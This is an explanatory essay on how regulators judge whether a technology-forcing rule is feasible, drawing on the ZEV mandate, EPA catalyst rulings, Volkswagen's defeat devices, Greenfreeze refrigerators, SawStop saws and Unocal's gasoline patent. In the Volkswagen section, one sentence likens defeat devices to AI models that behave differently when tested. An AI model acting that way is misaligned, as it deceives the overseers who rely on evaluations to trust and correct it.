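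Collantes and Sperling (2008), in *The origin of California's zero emission vehicle mandate*, reconstructed the decision from public records and about 50 confidential interviews. Sperling had some connection to the subject, having joined the board in 2007. They found that the idea came not only from Smith's speech, which usually gets the credit, but also from within the board's staff. Don Drachand, who ran the vehicle emissions division, had believed since perhaps 1988 that California would eventually have to require zero-emission cars, because gasoline cars grew dirtier as they aged and Californians were driving more every year.

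But the Impact made Drachand willing to demand battery cars now. Around the start of 1990, the board's staff had concluded that such cars were not very promising, and early drafts of the rule contained no quota for them. Drachand and his colleagues then drove the Impact and were extremely impressed. Collantes and Sperling think the drive influenced the quota more directly than the speech did.

The staff then relied heavily on the car to justify the rule. They cited GM's plans as evidence that good electric cars would be available by 1998. After consulting an engineering firm that had helped develop the Impact, they estimated that an electric car would cost $1,350 more than a gasoline car, and at most $3,500 more. They did not study how many people would buy a car with a short range and a long charging time. Andrew Wortman, a board member with an industry background, warned that owners would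 spend $3,000 to $4,000 on batteries every 15 months. No other member supported his motion to remove the quota.

The Impact also weakened the other carmakers' objections. Ford and Chrysler privately thought GM was overselling the car, but they judged it unwise to fight hard against a quota when the largest carmaker had said such cars were possible. The quota was also a small part of a larger set of rules and would not apply for eight years.

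### Did GM regret showing the car?

GM had reason to be unhappy with the rule. It expected the Impact to make up about 0.5 percent of its sales, a quarter of the share California would require in 1998. The rule also forced its competitors into a market GM considered tiny. Some people in the company had foreseen that regulators might use Smith's statements against GM.

Others inside GM welcomed the quota because it helped them argue for more money to develop the car. The company had also wanted to be seen as a technology leader and to learn new ways of engineering. According to Collantes and Sperling, it did learn a good deal. Its senior managers tolerated the rule at first and expected to negotiate the percentages down later.

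The industry largely succeeded. In March 1996, under intense pressure from carmakers and amid doubts about demand, the board replaced the quotas through 2002 with voluntary production goals. It kept the 10 percent quota for 2003, but that was later changed too. The Los Angeles Times' *1990 Vote Was the Spark That Drove Electric Cars* reported that GM launched the car anyway in late 1996 as the EV1, leasing it for about $500 a month.

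GM brought the Impact to market after the quota had gone, which it would have had little reason to do if it had simply regretted the car. The evidence shows disagreement within GM and resentment of the rule, but not that the company as a whole thought it should have kept the car secret. Even so, another firm could reasonably learn from the episode to be careful with prototypes, because Smith had described a car that was two-thirds ready and the regulators treated it as evidence for a sales quota.

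### Remedies and their limits

The most direct remedy is a subpoena, which orders a firm to hand over documents or testify. A grand jury obtained the carmakers' letters, and the EPA used subpoenas before its 1973 decision on the suspension. But a subpoena can recover only work that somebody has done and recorded. Nader alleged that carmakers had tested incomplete emission systems so that the EPA would have incomplete data. If he was right, even every test result would not have shown the EPA what a complete system could do.

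Employees often know which projects a company has shelved and why. Laws that protect whistleblowers from dismissal make it safer for them to tell a regulator, although doing so may still damage their careers. Their information also needs checking. A former employee of the engineering company TRW told the grand jury he had heard that GM bought more valves from TRW in return for slow work on a pollution device. Justice Department lawyers examined the sales figures and found that valve purchases had only risen in line with car sales.

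Rewards can make it worthwhile for a firm to go first. Los Angeles County rewarded Chrysler with orders for 1,000 cars, but that was too few to keep the company from rejoining its rivals. California's tradable credits could in principle have been worth up to $5,000 a car to a company that exceeded its quota, but GM expected to sell too few electric cars to meet its own quota. A firm will also discount any reward that depends on a strict rule if it thinks the regulator may later relax the rule.

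Limits on joint research agreements restore each firm's reason to compete, and a ban on joint statements makes each firm state its own position. The 1969 decree imposed both restrictions but still let companies share basic research and test methods. It could not stop them from reaching the same position separately. In 1973, with the decree in force, every carmaker told the EPA that catalysts were not ready. But Ford and GM were less pessimistic than Chrysler, and a joint statement might have hidden that difference.

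A regulator can use independent tests of suppliers' products to learn what is possible even if the regulated firms don't cooperate. The best example is California's approval of outside suppliers' exhaust devices in 1964, but the state board's J. B. Askew later testified that its members had not been satisfied with the devices. The board approved them to make the carmakers install their own systems, which worked better. The tactic succeeded because the carmakers had something better almost ready. If they hadn't, California drivers would have had to buy devices that the board thought inadequate.

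## Checking that the demonstration is real

A firm that says it can comply may overstate what it can do, and a firm that wants a delay may run tests that make a good device look bad. Five checks cover most of the ways a result can mislead. The first is whether everyone's tests measure the same thing, because otherwise the results can't be compared.

### The five checks

The regulator and the firms should agree on the fuel, the temperature, the length of the run and the passing score before testing begins. Otherwise, figures that look comparable may not be. In 1973 General Motors proposed limits for California of 0.76 grams of hydrocarbons and 5.7 grams of carbon monoxide per mile, while Ford proposed 1.2 and 17. GM's limits were much lower, but GM had assumed a significantly looser certification procedure. In the ruling printed by the U.S. Senate Committee on Public Works, Ruckelshaus called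 the two proposals hard to compare. The test should also resemble ordinary use. American law requires the EPA to keep its vehicle tests in line with actual driving conditions, including fuel, temperature, acceleration and altitude. A test is suspect if a product passes in one laboratory and fails in another, or passes in both but does much worse in customers' hands.

Someone with nothing to gain from the result should choose the units and run the test. All the roughly 500 cars in the EPA's 1972 data came from vehicle makers or suppliers of emission controls. The suppliers wanted their devices to pass, while the carmakers seeking a delay had a reason to want them to fail. Chrysler used test cycles that overstressed engine parts to expose their weak points, and parts had failed about ten times as often on these cycles as on the road. Such cycles are good for finding faults but not for predicting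 how many customers will have them. Ford counted five melted or cracked catalysts as failures. EPA staff compared them with 14 intact ones and found no statistically significant difference in how well they worked, although a sample that small could easily miss a moderate difference. Signs of such bias include an outsider getting a different result from the same unit, or a firm dropping or adjusting readings without giving a reason.

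The tester should then measure units from the production line, because engineers can build and tune a prototype more carefully than a factory can. Ford first showed the EPA that its 1975 test cars used about as much fuel as the cars it had submitted for certification in 1973. After questioning, it compared them with 1973 production cars and reported a 3.9 percent loss in fuel economy. Ruckelshaus gave the new comparison little weight, because Ford had traditionally set both its test cars and its certification cars to a different air-fuel mixture from the cars it sold. California guarded against such differences by requiring 90 percent of production cars to meet the certification limit. A demonstration fails this check if units bought from a shop do worse than the prototype, or if their results vary so widely that many miss the limit.

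A product also has to keep working for as long as the rule requires. The direct way to test this is to run several units for their full life, with only the maintenance an ordinary owner would pay for. Much of the 1972 data instead came from cars the companies had kept under rigid control. Failure appears as readings that climb with use, a run that stops early, or a new part fitted halfway through.

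The tester checks costs last because they depend on what it took to pass the other checks. In its 1972 report, the National Academy of Sciences estimated that the 1975 controls would add about $214 to a car's initial cost, compared with the controls on 1973 and 1974 models. In predicting that cars could comply, the EPA assumed that owners would also buy a replacement catalyst, which the $214 did not include. By 1973 the Academy's estimate had fallen to about $160, including $57 for the catalyst.

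Fuel can add as much to the cost of compliance as equipment. Chrysler expected the switch to unleaded gasoline to raise the price by 4 cents a gallon, while a consultants' study that Ruckelshaus found more persuasive put the increase in production cost at less than a quarter of a cent. For a car that travels 50,000 miles at 12.5 miles per gallon, the increase would total $160 by Chrysler's estimate and less than $10 by the study's. Costs left out of the accounting appear later as bills for parts, fuel or repairs, or as a price increase when the firm stops subsidizing the product. Industry estimates can also be too high. A California Air Resources Board report cites researchers who analyzed several decades of car prices and could not detect any effect of emission or safety rules. Carmakers may have absorbed some of the expense, however, so this does not prove that compliance was cheap.

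### Predicting 50,000 miles from 4,000

The EPA's decision of May 1972 had to rest on a prediction, because no car had yet completed 50,000 miles within the limits. According to the D.C. Circuit, the one test car that had met them at any mileage, Chrysler's number 333, did so only if the agency left out some high readings, which it blamed on engine malfunctions. The EPA kept only the cars with what it considered the most effective kind of control, a catalyst made with a noble metal such as platinum, and used this formula:

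emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

By 4,000 miles an engine is broken in and its emissions are fairly stable. The certification procedure also used 4,000 miles as its starting point. The agency applied the formula even to cars that had been driven farther. It also made several adjustments because the companies had not tested their cars under the conditions that would apply in 1975.

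- Lead in gasoline damages catalysts, and many companies had tested with lead-free fuel. The EPA expected "unleaded" gasoline in 1975 to contain an average of 0.03 grams of lead per gallon, picked up on the way to the filling station, so it usually raised the readings.
- Some companies had tuned their cars to emit less nitrogen oxide than the 1975 rule required, which increased the other two pollutants. The EPA lowered the readings for hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide to compensate.
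- The deterioration factor allowed for wear between 4,000 and 50,000 miles. A factor of 1.2 means that emissions rise by 20 percent.
- A prototype might have features that a factory could not reproduce, so the EPA raised its estimate to cover the gap between prototype and production.
- The agency planned to let manufacturers replace the catalyst once in 50,000 miles, and it reduced the deterioration factor to reflect this. No company had replaced a catalyst during its tests, so the EPA had to assume how much a new one would help, and it admitted that the figure was imprecise.

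A hypothetical car shows how these steps combine. It emits 0.25 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles, against a limit of 0.41. The company tuned it to the correct level of nitrogen oxides, so it needs no adjustment for them. The percentages and factors in the table are also hypothetical.

| Step | Calculation | Hydrocarbons, grams per mile |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype at 4,000 miles on lead-free gasoline | | 0.250 |
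| Add 10 percent for lead | 0.250 × 1.10 | 0.275 |
| Add 20 percent for production | 0.275 × 1.20 | 0.330 |
| Wear to 50,000 miles with the original catalyst | 0.330 × 1.40 | 0.462 (fails) |
| Wear to 50,000 miles with one new catalyst | 0.330 × 1.20 | 0.396 (passes) |

The car passes only because of the assumption about the new catalyst. If the last factor is 1.25 instead of 1.20, the prediction is 0.413 grams and the car fails. The EPA's factor of about 0.8 for Ford's cars would give 0.264 grams, and the National Academy's 2.5 would give 0.825. The first reading is uncertain too. The Academy thought the companies' data could be off by 20 to 30 percent, and an error of up to 20 percent in the first reading could put the final prediction anywhere from 0.317 to 0.475 grams.

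A regulator in this position can learn more by calculating how much wear could raise emissions before the car would fail. Here the factor is 0.41 divided by 0.33, or about 1.24. The regulator can then ask whether there is good evidence that wear will raise emissions by less than 24 percent. One of the two Ford test fleets described earlier stayed below that figure up to 36,000 miles and the other went far above it, so evidence from real cars at the time could have supported either conclusion.

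The same calculation works for Chrysler's car number 333. With the lead adjustment, it emitted 0.27 grams of hydrocarbons at 4,000 miles, so it would fail at any factor above about 1.5. The EPA used a factor of 0.67, which gives 0.18 grams. The Academy's factor would have given 0.68 grams. The agency based its favorable prediction for the three big carmakers on this car, one Ford, and a hypothetical General Motors car with a catalyst that GM had hardly tested.

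After the court found the method unreliable, the EPA revised it for the 1973 decision. It sent a draft to the carmakers on 9 March and changed many of the features they disputed. It stopped relying on the best single car and looked for the best control system in each family of engines. Its staff then ran a quarter of a million calculations to simulate how results would vary from test to test and car to car, and Ruckelshaus relied only on predictions with 95 percent confidence.

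This higher standard would change the verdict on the invented car. Suppose the best estimate of its deterioration factor is 1.20, with normally distributed errors and a standard deviation of 0.10. There is about a two in three chance that the true factor is below 1.24. The car passes on the best estimate, but to pass with 95 percent confidence it would need a best estimate of about 1.08 or lower. A regulator should decide how much confidence it needs before seeing the results, because otherwise it can choose the level that gives the answer it wants.

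### Witnesses who stand to lose

No test could show whether factories could make ten million catalysts without a breakdown. In 1973 Ruckelshaus had only forecasts, so he considered what each witness stood to gain. He wrote that he might well have discounted the warnings if they had come only from carmakers, who had "an obvious interest in painting a dark picture." But Walker Manufacturing, which made the metal containers for catalysts, gave the same warning in the strongest terms, and the catalyst maker W. R. Grace gave a milder version. Other suppliers were more confident about their own plants, but none denied that the process as a whole might run into trouble. Ruckelshaus gave weight to the suppliers' testimony as evidence against interest, since a delay would cost them sales.

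But the suppliers also had a reason to agree with the carmakers, who were their customers. Engelhard Industries, a catalyst maker, had testified aggressively at the 1972 hearings, and its representative later said Chrysler had refused to buy its catalysts partly for that reason. In September 1972 Chrysler had chosen Universal Oil Products to supply a type of catalyst, although all nine cars on which it had tested that type used Engelhard's version. Chrysler gave technical reasons, but Ruckelshaus did not find them fully convincing. He thought price had been a dominant influence, although the difference was only about $5 a car. He could not determine whether Chrysler had also meant to punish Engelhard.

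Other suppliers may have heard Engelhard's story and concluded that contradicting a carmaker was risky, since a lost contract could end their sales while a year's delay would only postpone them. Their warnings about production were therefore weaker evidence than Ruckelshaus thought. General Motors fitted catalysts to most of its 1975 cars, which suggests that the production risk was smaller than the suppliers feared.

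A witness can also speak against its interest on one subject and for it on another. Several suppliers told the EPA that introducing catalysts only in California would raise the price of components because they could not produce enough to keep costs down, which was an argument for larger orders. Ruckelshaus noted that the same companies thought they might reduce or avoid the increase by using smaller or existing factories. The carmakers also made some damaging admissions. Chrysler had warned that a failing catalyst could be dangerous, but its written submission said that the car sometimes drove better after such a failure.

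A promise backed by money is usually better evidence than an opinion. Walker offered to guarantee that a melting catalyst would not burn through its container. If one did, the company would have to pay, whoever its customers were. A regulator can ask any firm making a demonstration for a similar guarantee, and a refusal would be a reason to examine the result more closely.

### Volkswagen's diesel cars

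Volkswagen sold diesel cars in the United States that passed the official emission test but polluted far more on the road. Automotive Fleet reports that the company began designing the engine in 2006 for a project to sell "clean" diesels to Americans. Its engineers realized they could not meet the stricter limits due in 2007, so they developed software to cheat the test.

According to the Department of Justice's *Rule 11 Plea Agreement*, a manufacturer seeking certification for a car had to send the EPA its test results, a description of every device that could change how the emission controls worked, and a signed application. The agency would not certify a car with a "defeat device," which makes the controls less effective in normal driving without an accepted justification. But the application was useful only if the company described its devices honestly.

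Laboratories test cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stands still. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on, but reduced their effectiveness in normal driving. EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* reports that about 590,000 cars in the United States, from model years 2009 to 2016, had such software.

The discovery began as an attempt to check a feasibility demonstration. In 2013 the International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organization, wanted to find out for European governments whether diesels could be clean in real use, which growing evidence had called into doubt. If diesels sold in America were clean on the road, Europe would have proof that it was possible. The ICCT hired engineers at West Virginia University for about $69,000, according to Thiruvengadam (2019).

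The engineers tested a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5 with portable equipment that measured the exhaust as each car was driven. ICCT's *In-use emissions testing of light-duty diesel vehicles in the U.S* describes set routes in California and a trip of nearly 4,000 kilometers between California and Washington State. Two of the cars were also tested at the California Air Resources Board's laboratory. On the road, one Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). Wear was an unlikely explanation, because the Jetta had been driven 4,710 miles when its test began and the Passat 15,226.

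High emissions from two cars did not prove that Volkswagen had cheated, because a fault or hard driving can also raise emissions. The ICCT reported the results to the EPA, the California board and Volkswagen, and the regulators investigated further. In 2014 Volkswagen announced a software update that it presented as a repair. The Truth About Cars' *Indictment* (2016) reports that the update also let the software use the angle of the steering wheel to recognize a test more accurately, since a car tested on rollers doesn't need steering. In September 2015 the EPA formally accused the company of violating the Clean Air Act. It found that the cars with 2-liter engines emitted up to 40 times the permitted level of nitrogen oxides, and later found that those with 3-liter engines emitted up to nine times the limit.

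Volkswagen clearly misled regulators. Its lawyer told the court that the company was pleading guilty "because it is guilty on all three counts" (Fortune, 2017). One count was conspiracy to defraud the United States and Volkswagen's American customers, and the Department of Justice said the scheme included lying to the EPA about whether the cars complied.

It is much less clear that the false result affected a rule. The United States had set the new limits in steps from 1998 and required full compliance by the 2007 model year, before these cars went on sale, so Volkswagen's tests won it certificates but could not have persuaded the EPA to adopt the limits. Rival carmakers may have felt pressure to match a cheap diesel that seemed to comply, but the criminal charges, which were about deceiving regulators and customers, do not establish any effect on competitors.

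The case also shows that an outside engineering firm may not be independent. IAV, a German contractor, helped design, test and install the cheating software, according to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Volkswagen*, and agreed to pay a $35 million criminal penalty. Volkswagen's plea agreement describes an unnamed engineering company, apparently IAV, in which Volkswagen owned half the shares and was the largest customer. Before accepting a laboratory's report, a regulator should ask who owns it and who provides most of its income.

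Testing production cars in an independent laboratory would not have caught Volkswagen, because the software would have detected that test too. The regulator also needs measurements under conditions that the product cannot identify as a test. AI models that behave differently when tested present a similar problem. A week after accusing Volkswagen, the EPA announced that it would add screening for defeat devices to its compliance checks. European officials were already working on road tests for new cars, and ICCT (2014) had collected data from 97 trips in 15 diesel cars, covering 6,400 kilometers.

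The laboratory could buy Alder's heaters from ordinary shops, run the agreed test, and then place some in homes with separate instruments to record carbon monoxide. If they emitted 8 milligrams an hour in the laboratory and 60 in a living room, Alder would have to explain the difference before the regulator could rely on its burner as evidence that the rule is feasible.

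## Showing that other firms could copy it

Suppose Alder's heaters pass in the laboratory and in people's living rooms. The regulator then knows that Alder can meet the limit, but the rule would also bind the four firms that make the other 95 percent of heaters. Those firms would have to know how to build the burner and fit it to their own models. They would also need the legal right to use it, enough burners and tools to supply the whole market, and a cost they can bear even on their cheapest product.

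A firm can have some of these and still not comply. Ford and Chrysler held licenses for Honda's engine but made little use of them. Honda's conversion of a Chevrolet Impala was evidence that the design could work in a large car, but Honda's engineers did the conversion, so nobody learned whether GM's engineers could repeat it. For the heater, the regulator could give an independent workshop a rival's model, one of Alder's burners and the written instructions, and see whether the workshop can make it pass without Alder's help.

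In the three cases below, the technology worked and other firms were able to make something similar. The cases differ mainly in who had the right to do so.

### A refrigerator that anyone could build

By 1992 refrigerator makers had to find a replacement for CFCs, which they used as the refrigerant and in the insulating foam. They and their suppliers argued that the chemical industry's new compounds were the only solution in the short to medium term. The Open University's *Greenfreeze* points out that some of the suppliers owned patents on those compounds.

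Two German scientists had been cooling refrigerators with a mixture of propane and butane, which are common fuels. The environmental group Greenpeace met them in February 1992 and took the idea to DKK Scharfenstein, an East German refrigerator maker that was short of money. Greenpeace invested 26,000 marks in mid-1992 and ordered ten prototypes, according to Down To Earth's *The Greenfreeze revolution* (1993). The Treuhand, the agency selling off East Germany's state companies, planned to liquidate the firm. The Los Angeles Times' *Case Study* describes how the managers used publicity for the new refrigerator to make the agency back down. Investors bought the company, by then renamed Foron, in January 1993.

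Established makers objected to the cost and to the fire risk from hydrocarbons. Chemical companies, according to their opponent Greenpeace, also warned that the group's campaign would "interrupt the cold-chain," the refrigerated storage and transport that keep food fresh. Greenpeace answered doubts about demand by collecting orders before production began. Down To Earth's *Freezing the green fridge* reports more than 43,000 orders, and later accounts give 65,000 or 70,000. The first refrigerators left the assembly line on 15 March 1993 and sold for about $400. Foron had sold 100,000 by September.

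Other makers followed within two months. In May 1993 AEG, Bosch, Siemens, Liebherr and Electrolux showed their first hydrocarbon models at a trade fair in China, according to *25 Years Greenfreeze*, a brochure from the German development agency GIZ. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *Review of CFC and HFC-free refrigerators worldwide* dates the Bosch-Siemens group's switch to the same year, and by December every German manufacturer was changing over. Two months is too short to design a refrigerator from nothing, so the established firms had probably been working on hydrocarbons for some time and were better prepared than their objections suggested.

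Copying was easy partly because the gases were ordinary and nobody owned them. Manufacturers had used similar refrigerants some 40 years earlier, before CFCs replaced them. NBC New York's *Climate-Friendly Greenfreezers Come to the United States* quotes an interview in which one of the two scientists, Dr. Preisendanz, said that "it cannot be patented because all we have done is find the right mix." Manufacturers also had the factories already, and they had to change their refrigerant and foam anyway because of the Montreal Protocol.

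But they did not have to copy the whole design. The historian Sylvia Wölfel explains that DKK Scharfenstein insulated its refrigerator with polystyrene, which East German factories still used because of shortages but West German manufacturers considered obsolete. It insulated less well than foam made with CFCs, so the walls had to be thicker. Greenpeace's history *Greenfreeze* (2024) records that Greenfreeze refrigerators later used foam made with cyclopentane, another hydrocarbon. Some features of a demonstration may exist only for local reasons, so a regulator should ask whether rivals can get the same result in their own way.

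The refrigerator also affected a funding rule. In October 1993, after German representatives intervened, a World Bank committee decided that money for phasing out CFCs could fund hydrocarbon projects as well as projects using HFC-134a, the refrigerant DuPont was making. The technology spread more slowly outside Germany. Whirlpool announced a switch in Argentina in 1997, and the Italian low-price maker Candy followed in 1999.

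### A saw that stops when it touches skin

A table saw has a spinning blade that sticks up through a flat table, and the user pushes wood into it by hand. In SawStop's version, the blade carries a small electrical signal that changes when skin touches the metal. A brake then stops the blade, and the blade's momentum carries it below the table. Afterward, the user has to replace the brake cartridge, which costs about $95, and usually the blade too.

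A patent attorney founded SawStop in 2000 and first tried to license the device to other companies. When that failed, the company turned to the government, according to a New York Times report quoted in the forum thread *NYT article on possible US mandate of SawStop technology* (2024). On 15 April 2003 the inventor, Stephen Gass, and others petitioned the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) to require this kind of protection on all table saws. Saws with the device have been on sale since 2004.

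The CPSC opened a rulemaking in October 2011, proposed a rule in May 2017 and revised it in November 2023. The revised proposal, *Safety Standard Addressing Blade-Contact Injuries on Table Saws* (2023), contains most of the evidence. It would have limited the depth of cut to 3.5 millimeters when a test probe, a substitute for a finger, approached the blade at one meter per second. The staff started from 4 millimeters, because a deeper cut tends to need complex treatment, and subtracted half a millimeter because the probe has no outer skin.

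The saw passed easily. CPSC staff measured cuts of 1.5 to 2.8 millimeters in 11 runs. SawStop also reported that the brake had fired more than 7,000 times in customers' workshops, with no severe injury.

Critics doubted that the device would suit the small, portable bench saws that make up about 79 percent of sales. The staff tested SawStop's smallest model, which weighs 68 pounds, and it also passed. They then fitted a SawStop brake to a 33-pound battery-powered saw and triggered it by remote control. The blade stopped, and the saw jumped about an inch but was undamaged. This was good evidence that a light frame can survive the shock, but it did not show that a complete system in such a saw would detect a finger and stop the blade in time.

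### What the saw would cost

SawStop estimated in 2012 that its system added about $58 to the cost of a saw, and another firm estimated $74. Rivals would also have to redesign their saws and retool. Gass said tooling for SawStop's first bench saw cost about $700,000. The Power Tool Institute, the trade association for most of the other makers, expected each manufacturer to spend $2 million to $10 million. SawStop predicted in 2015 that the price of a bench saw would rise by no more than $150, while the Institute had estimated $100 to $800 before any royalty.

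CPSC staff expected that the cheapest bench saws, which sold for less than $150, would cost $400 or more under the rule, and that total sales of table saws would fall by 17 to 50 percent. They compared these losses with the annual cost of about 49,000 injuries that needed medical treatment, which they put at $3.97 billion. Amputations were about 9 percent of the injuries and more than half of the cost.

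The table gives the staff's estimates for one saw over its working life, in 2021 dollars. The cost of the rule includes replacement parts and the loss to people who would no longer buy a saw.

| Type of saw | Injury costs avoided, if the device prevents 90 percent | Cost of the rule, low estimate | Cost of the rule, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bench (portable) | $3,153 | $338 | $1,210 |
| Contractor (larger) | $5,175 | $531 | $1,376 |
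| Cabinet (heaviest) | $11,579 | $576 | $1,276 |

The CPSC used such figures to calculate a net benefit of $1.28 billion to $2.32 billion a year. It says it assumes the device is 90 percent effective, but its calculation counts all the injury costs, as if the device prevented every injury. Correcting this mistake lowers the net benefit to about $1.1 billion to $2.1 billion a year, so the benefits still exceed the costs.

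Two other assumptions matter more. One is the value of pain and suffering, which the staff based on jury awards and which accounted for 69 percent of the injury costs. Without pain and suffering, the benefit for a bench saw would be roughly $980, between the low and high estimates of the cost.

The other assumption concerned blade guards. Since 2010 a voluntary industry standard had required a better guard on new saws, and the CPSC could not legally issue a mandatory rule if the voluntary standard was likely to reduce the risk adequately. The agency's study of injuries in 2017 found that saws without the new guard were about seven times as dangerous as saws with it. The Power Tool Institute's *Facts About CPSC’s Proposed Table Saw Rule* argues that the voluntary standards are working. But emergency rooms treated about 30,000 blade injuries a year from 2010 to 2021, with no significant decline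 as the new guards spread. Many users also take the guards off. The CPSC trusted the long trend over the single year's study, which was reasonable because cautious people may have been more likely to buy the newer saws. It admitted that if the guards worked as well as the study suggested, the rule's net benefit might be slightly negative.

### Patents, and the end of the proposal

Competitors' other main objection was that the rule would give SawStop a monopoly. By 2015 Bosch had built a saw that pulled its blade below the table with a small explosive charge. In CPSC tests it cut 1.8 to 2.5 millimeters into the probe, performing about as well as SawStop's, without ruining the blade. This was strong evidence that another firm could comply. SawStop filed a patent complaint that July, and in January 2017 the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe American patents,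 barred Bosch from importing and selling the saw. The CPSC published its first proposed rule four months later.

Bosch and SawStop settled in 2018, but Bosch did not bring the saw back. In *COPF Letter to TTS and SawStop*, CPSC commissioner Feldman (2023) wrote to SawStop and its new owner, the German company TTS, that Gass alone had more than 100 patents related to the technology and that nobody had promised to license them to competitors. A TTS executive had told the agency in 2019 that the company would not work out a license until doing so no longer looked like "a futile exercise." Feldman asked for a commitment to fair, reasonable and nondiscriminatory terms, a patent owner's standard promise to license everyone who needs the patent at a moderate price.

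On 28 February 2024, SawStop (2024) offered to give the public one important patent, number 9,724,840, on the day the rule took effect. Opponents had called that patent their main obstacle. But the Power Tool Institute said its members could not begin development before the rule took effect, because SawStop could sue them over prototypes. A company that waited for the patent would have lost all 36 months that the proposed rule gave manufacturers to prepare.

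The CPSC had also pointed to a third design, by the Austrian company Felder, which senses a hand near the blade and pulls the blade down with electromagnets. In May 2024 SawStop sued Felder over three other patents. *Statement of Commissioners Peter A. Feldman and Douglas Dziak* (2024) treats the lawsuit as proof that SawStop meant to control who could comply. The suit made Felder's saw much weaker evidence that rivals could comply without SawStop, though it did not establish that Felder had infringed.

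In August 2025 the CPSC, now led by acting chairman Feldman, announced it was dropping the proposal. He said that rules CPSC leaders considered costly or harmful to competition were no longer priorities, and objected to giving "unfair market advantages to foreign competitors." The formal withdrawal appeared in the Federal Register (2025) on 29 September, so any new attempt has to begin with a new proposal. Woodshop News' *Public Comment Period Open for Industry Safety Standards* (2026) reports that a private standards committee sought comments from July to September 2026 on a standard for industrial table saws. That standard is voluntary and covers large commercial machines.

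More than 22 years after the petition, there was still no rule, even though anyone could buy and test the saw. The unsettled patents were part of the reason, because they gave opponents an argument that more testing of the saw could not answer. The CPSC also took eight years just to open the rulemaking, and its final decision followed a change in its leadership. Morrison Foerster's *CPSC Declares a Regulatory “Turning Point”* describes how a court briefly reinstated ousted commissioners before the Supreme Court put that ruling on hold.

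### Gasoline with a hidden patent

SawStop's competitors knew about its patents from the start, but California's refiners did not learn of Unocal's patent until January 1995, more than three years after the state had adopted a gasoline standard that the patent partly covered. Unocal had given the California Air Resources Board research for that standard without mentioning its patent application.

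Unocal's evidence that compliance was feasible was sound, because the refiners were able to make the gasoline. But they would have to pay Unocal royalties on its patent. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that state energy officials thought the royalties could add as much as $500 million a year to the price of gasoline, while Unocal said they would not exceed $150 million. The refiners had already tried and failed to invalidate the patent in court.

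In March 2003 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition law, accused Unocal of gaining a monopoly by misleading the board. An administrative judge dismissed the complaint that November, but the commissioners reversed him in July 2004 and sent the case to trial. The trial ended in January 2005, and the two sides were still filing their final arguments when Chevron agreed to buy Unocal for $16.4 billion.

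The FTC also had to review the purchase, and it settled both matters together in June 2005. Under the settlement, *In the Matter of Chevron Corporation and Unocal Corporation*, the companies agreed to stop enforcing the patents on gasoline that met California's standard, drop their lawsuits and collect no more royalties. The FTC said in its statement on the settlement that it got everything it had asked for. Unocal admitted no violation, and no court decided whether it had deceived the board. Drivers who said they had already overpaid continued with private lawsuits, which ended in a $48 million settlement, according to Tycko & Zavareei, a law firm that represented them.

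Refiners therefore waited more than ten years after Unocal's announcement to be free of the patents. Chevron's purchase of Unocal probably made the settlement easier, because Chevron needed the FTC's approval and had once opposed the patents. A regulator can't count on such a purchase, and the board could easily have asked Unocal about patents in 1991.

### Promises to license before the rule

A regulator has the most influence over a patent owner before adopting the rule, because the owner wants the rule and may not get it without promising to license its patents. TTS put off discussing licenses because it doubted there would be a rule, and commissioners doubted the rule because there were no licenses. The owner could solve this by filing binding license terms that apply only if the regulator adopts the rule, so it would give up nothing if the proposal failed.

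The promise should cover every patent and pending application that a competitor might need, including those that the owner's affiliates hold, and set a maximum royalty that still gives the inventor a reason to come forward. It should also bind anyone who later buys the patents, since SawStop itself was sold in 2017. It should allow competitors to build and test prototypes as soon as the regulator proposes the rule.

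Regulators can easily overlook royalties when they add up costs. In Alder's case, suppose a clean heater costs $15 more to build, is worth $40 to the public, and carries a royalty of $45. A competitor then pays $60 more per heater. But an economist would count only the $15 as a cost to society, because the royalty moves money from one firm to another without using up labor or materials. The rule passes the cost-benefit test, yet buyers may pay more than the benefit is worth and small makers may close. CPSC staff left royalties out of the cost of the saw rule for the same reason, and could not estimate how large the royalties would be. A regulator should report what competitors will pay as a separate figure.

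### Compulsory licenses

If the owner refuses, the government may be able to force it to license the patent. *Compulsory Licensing of Patented Inventions* (Thomas, 2013) defines a compulsory license as permission to use an invention without its owner's consent, usually with government approval and in return for payment. American law allows this only in particular circumstances.

One of the laws that allows it is the Clean Air Act. Congress added the provision in December 1970, in the same law that set the 1975 car standards. OpenJurist's *42 USC 7608* reproduces the conditions, which work in this order:

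1. The head of the EPA applies to the Attorney General.
2. The Attorney General must find that a firm needs the patent to comply with certain rules on new industrial plants, toxic air pollutants or new vehicles, and cannot reasonably obtain it.
3. There must be no reasonable alternative way to comply.
4. The lack of a license must threaten to reduce competition substantially or create a monopoly.
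5. The Attorney General may then take the matter to a federal court, which may order the owner to license the patent on reasonable terms.

The EPA adopted procedures for mandatory patent licensing in 1994, and a firm that has to comply can petition the agency to start the process. Two of the requirements are that the firm show it made reasonable efforts to get a license on similar terms and that each application cover only one patent (J. J. Keller, 2022).

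These conditions suit a single patent that everyone needs. Meeting them would be slow for a collection as large as SawStop's, because a competitor might need several patents and would have to make the case for each. An application could also fail because another design existed, even a costly one. A license gives a firm the right to use an invention, but not the inventor's help in making it work.

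The provision would not have helped in either American case above. It does not apply to consumer products, and the CPSC told people who asked for an open license that it had no authority to license patents or control prices. California's gasoline standard was a state rule, and the provision covers only the federal requirements it lists. A regulator should find out whether it has such a power before it relies on one firm's patented solution. If it has none, it can ask the legislature for one or make the owner's promise a condition of going ahead. Courts can also order licenses to settle a competition case, as in the 1969 decree against the carmakers, but only after someone has sued.

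### Performance standards and extra time for small firms

A regulator can reduce its dependence on one inventor by specifying the result instead of the device. The saw proposal limited the depth of a cut and left manufacturers free to stop the blade, pull it down or invent something else. The CPSC expected this to encourage new designs.

But a performance standard helps only if another design can meet it without infringing a patent. Bosch's saw worked differently from SawStop's and still infringed two of SawStop's patents. In California, Unocal had patented gasoline with some of the properties the standard required, so a refiner could infringe by complying. Before proposing a limit, the regulator should have a patent lawyer examine at least two designs that could meet it. If both infringe, letting firms choose their own design does little to help them comply.

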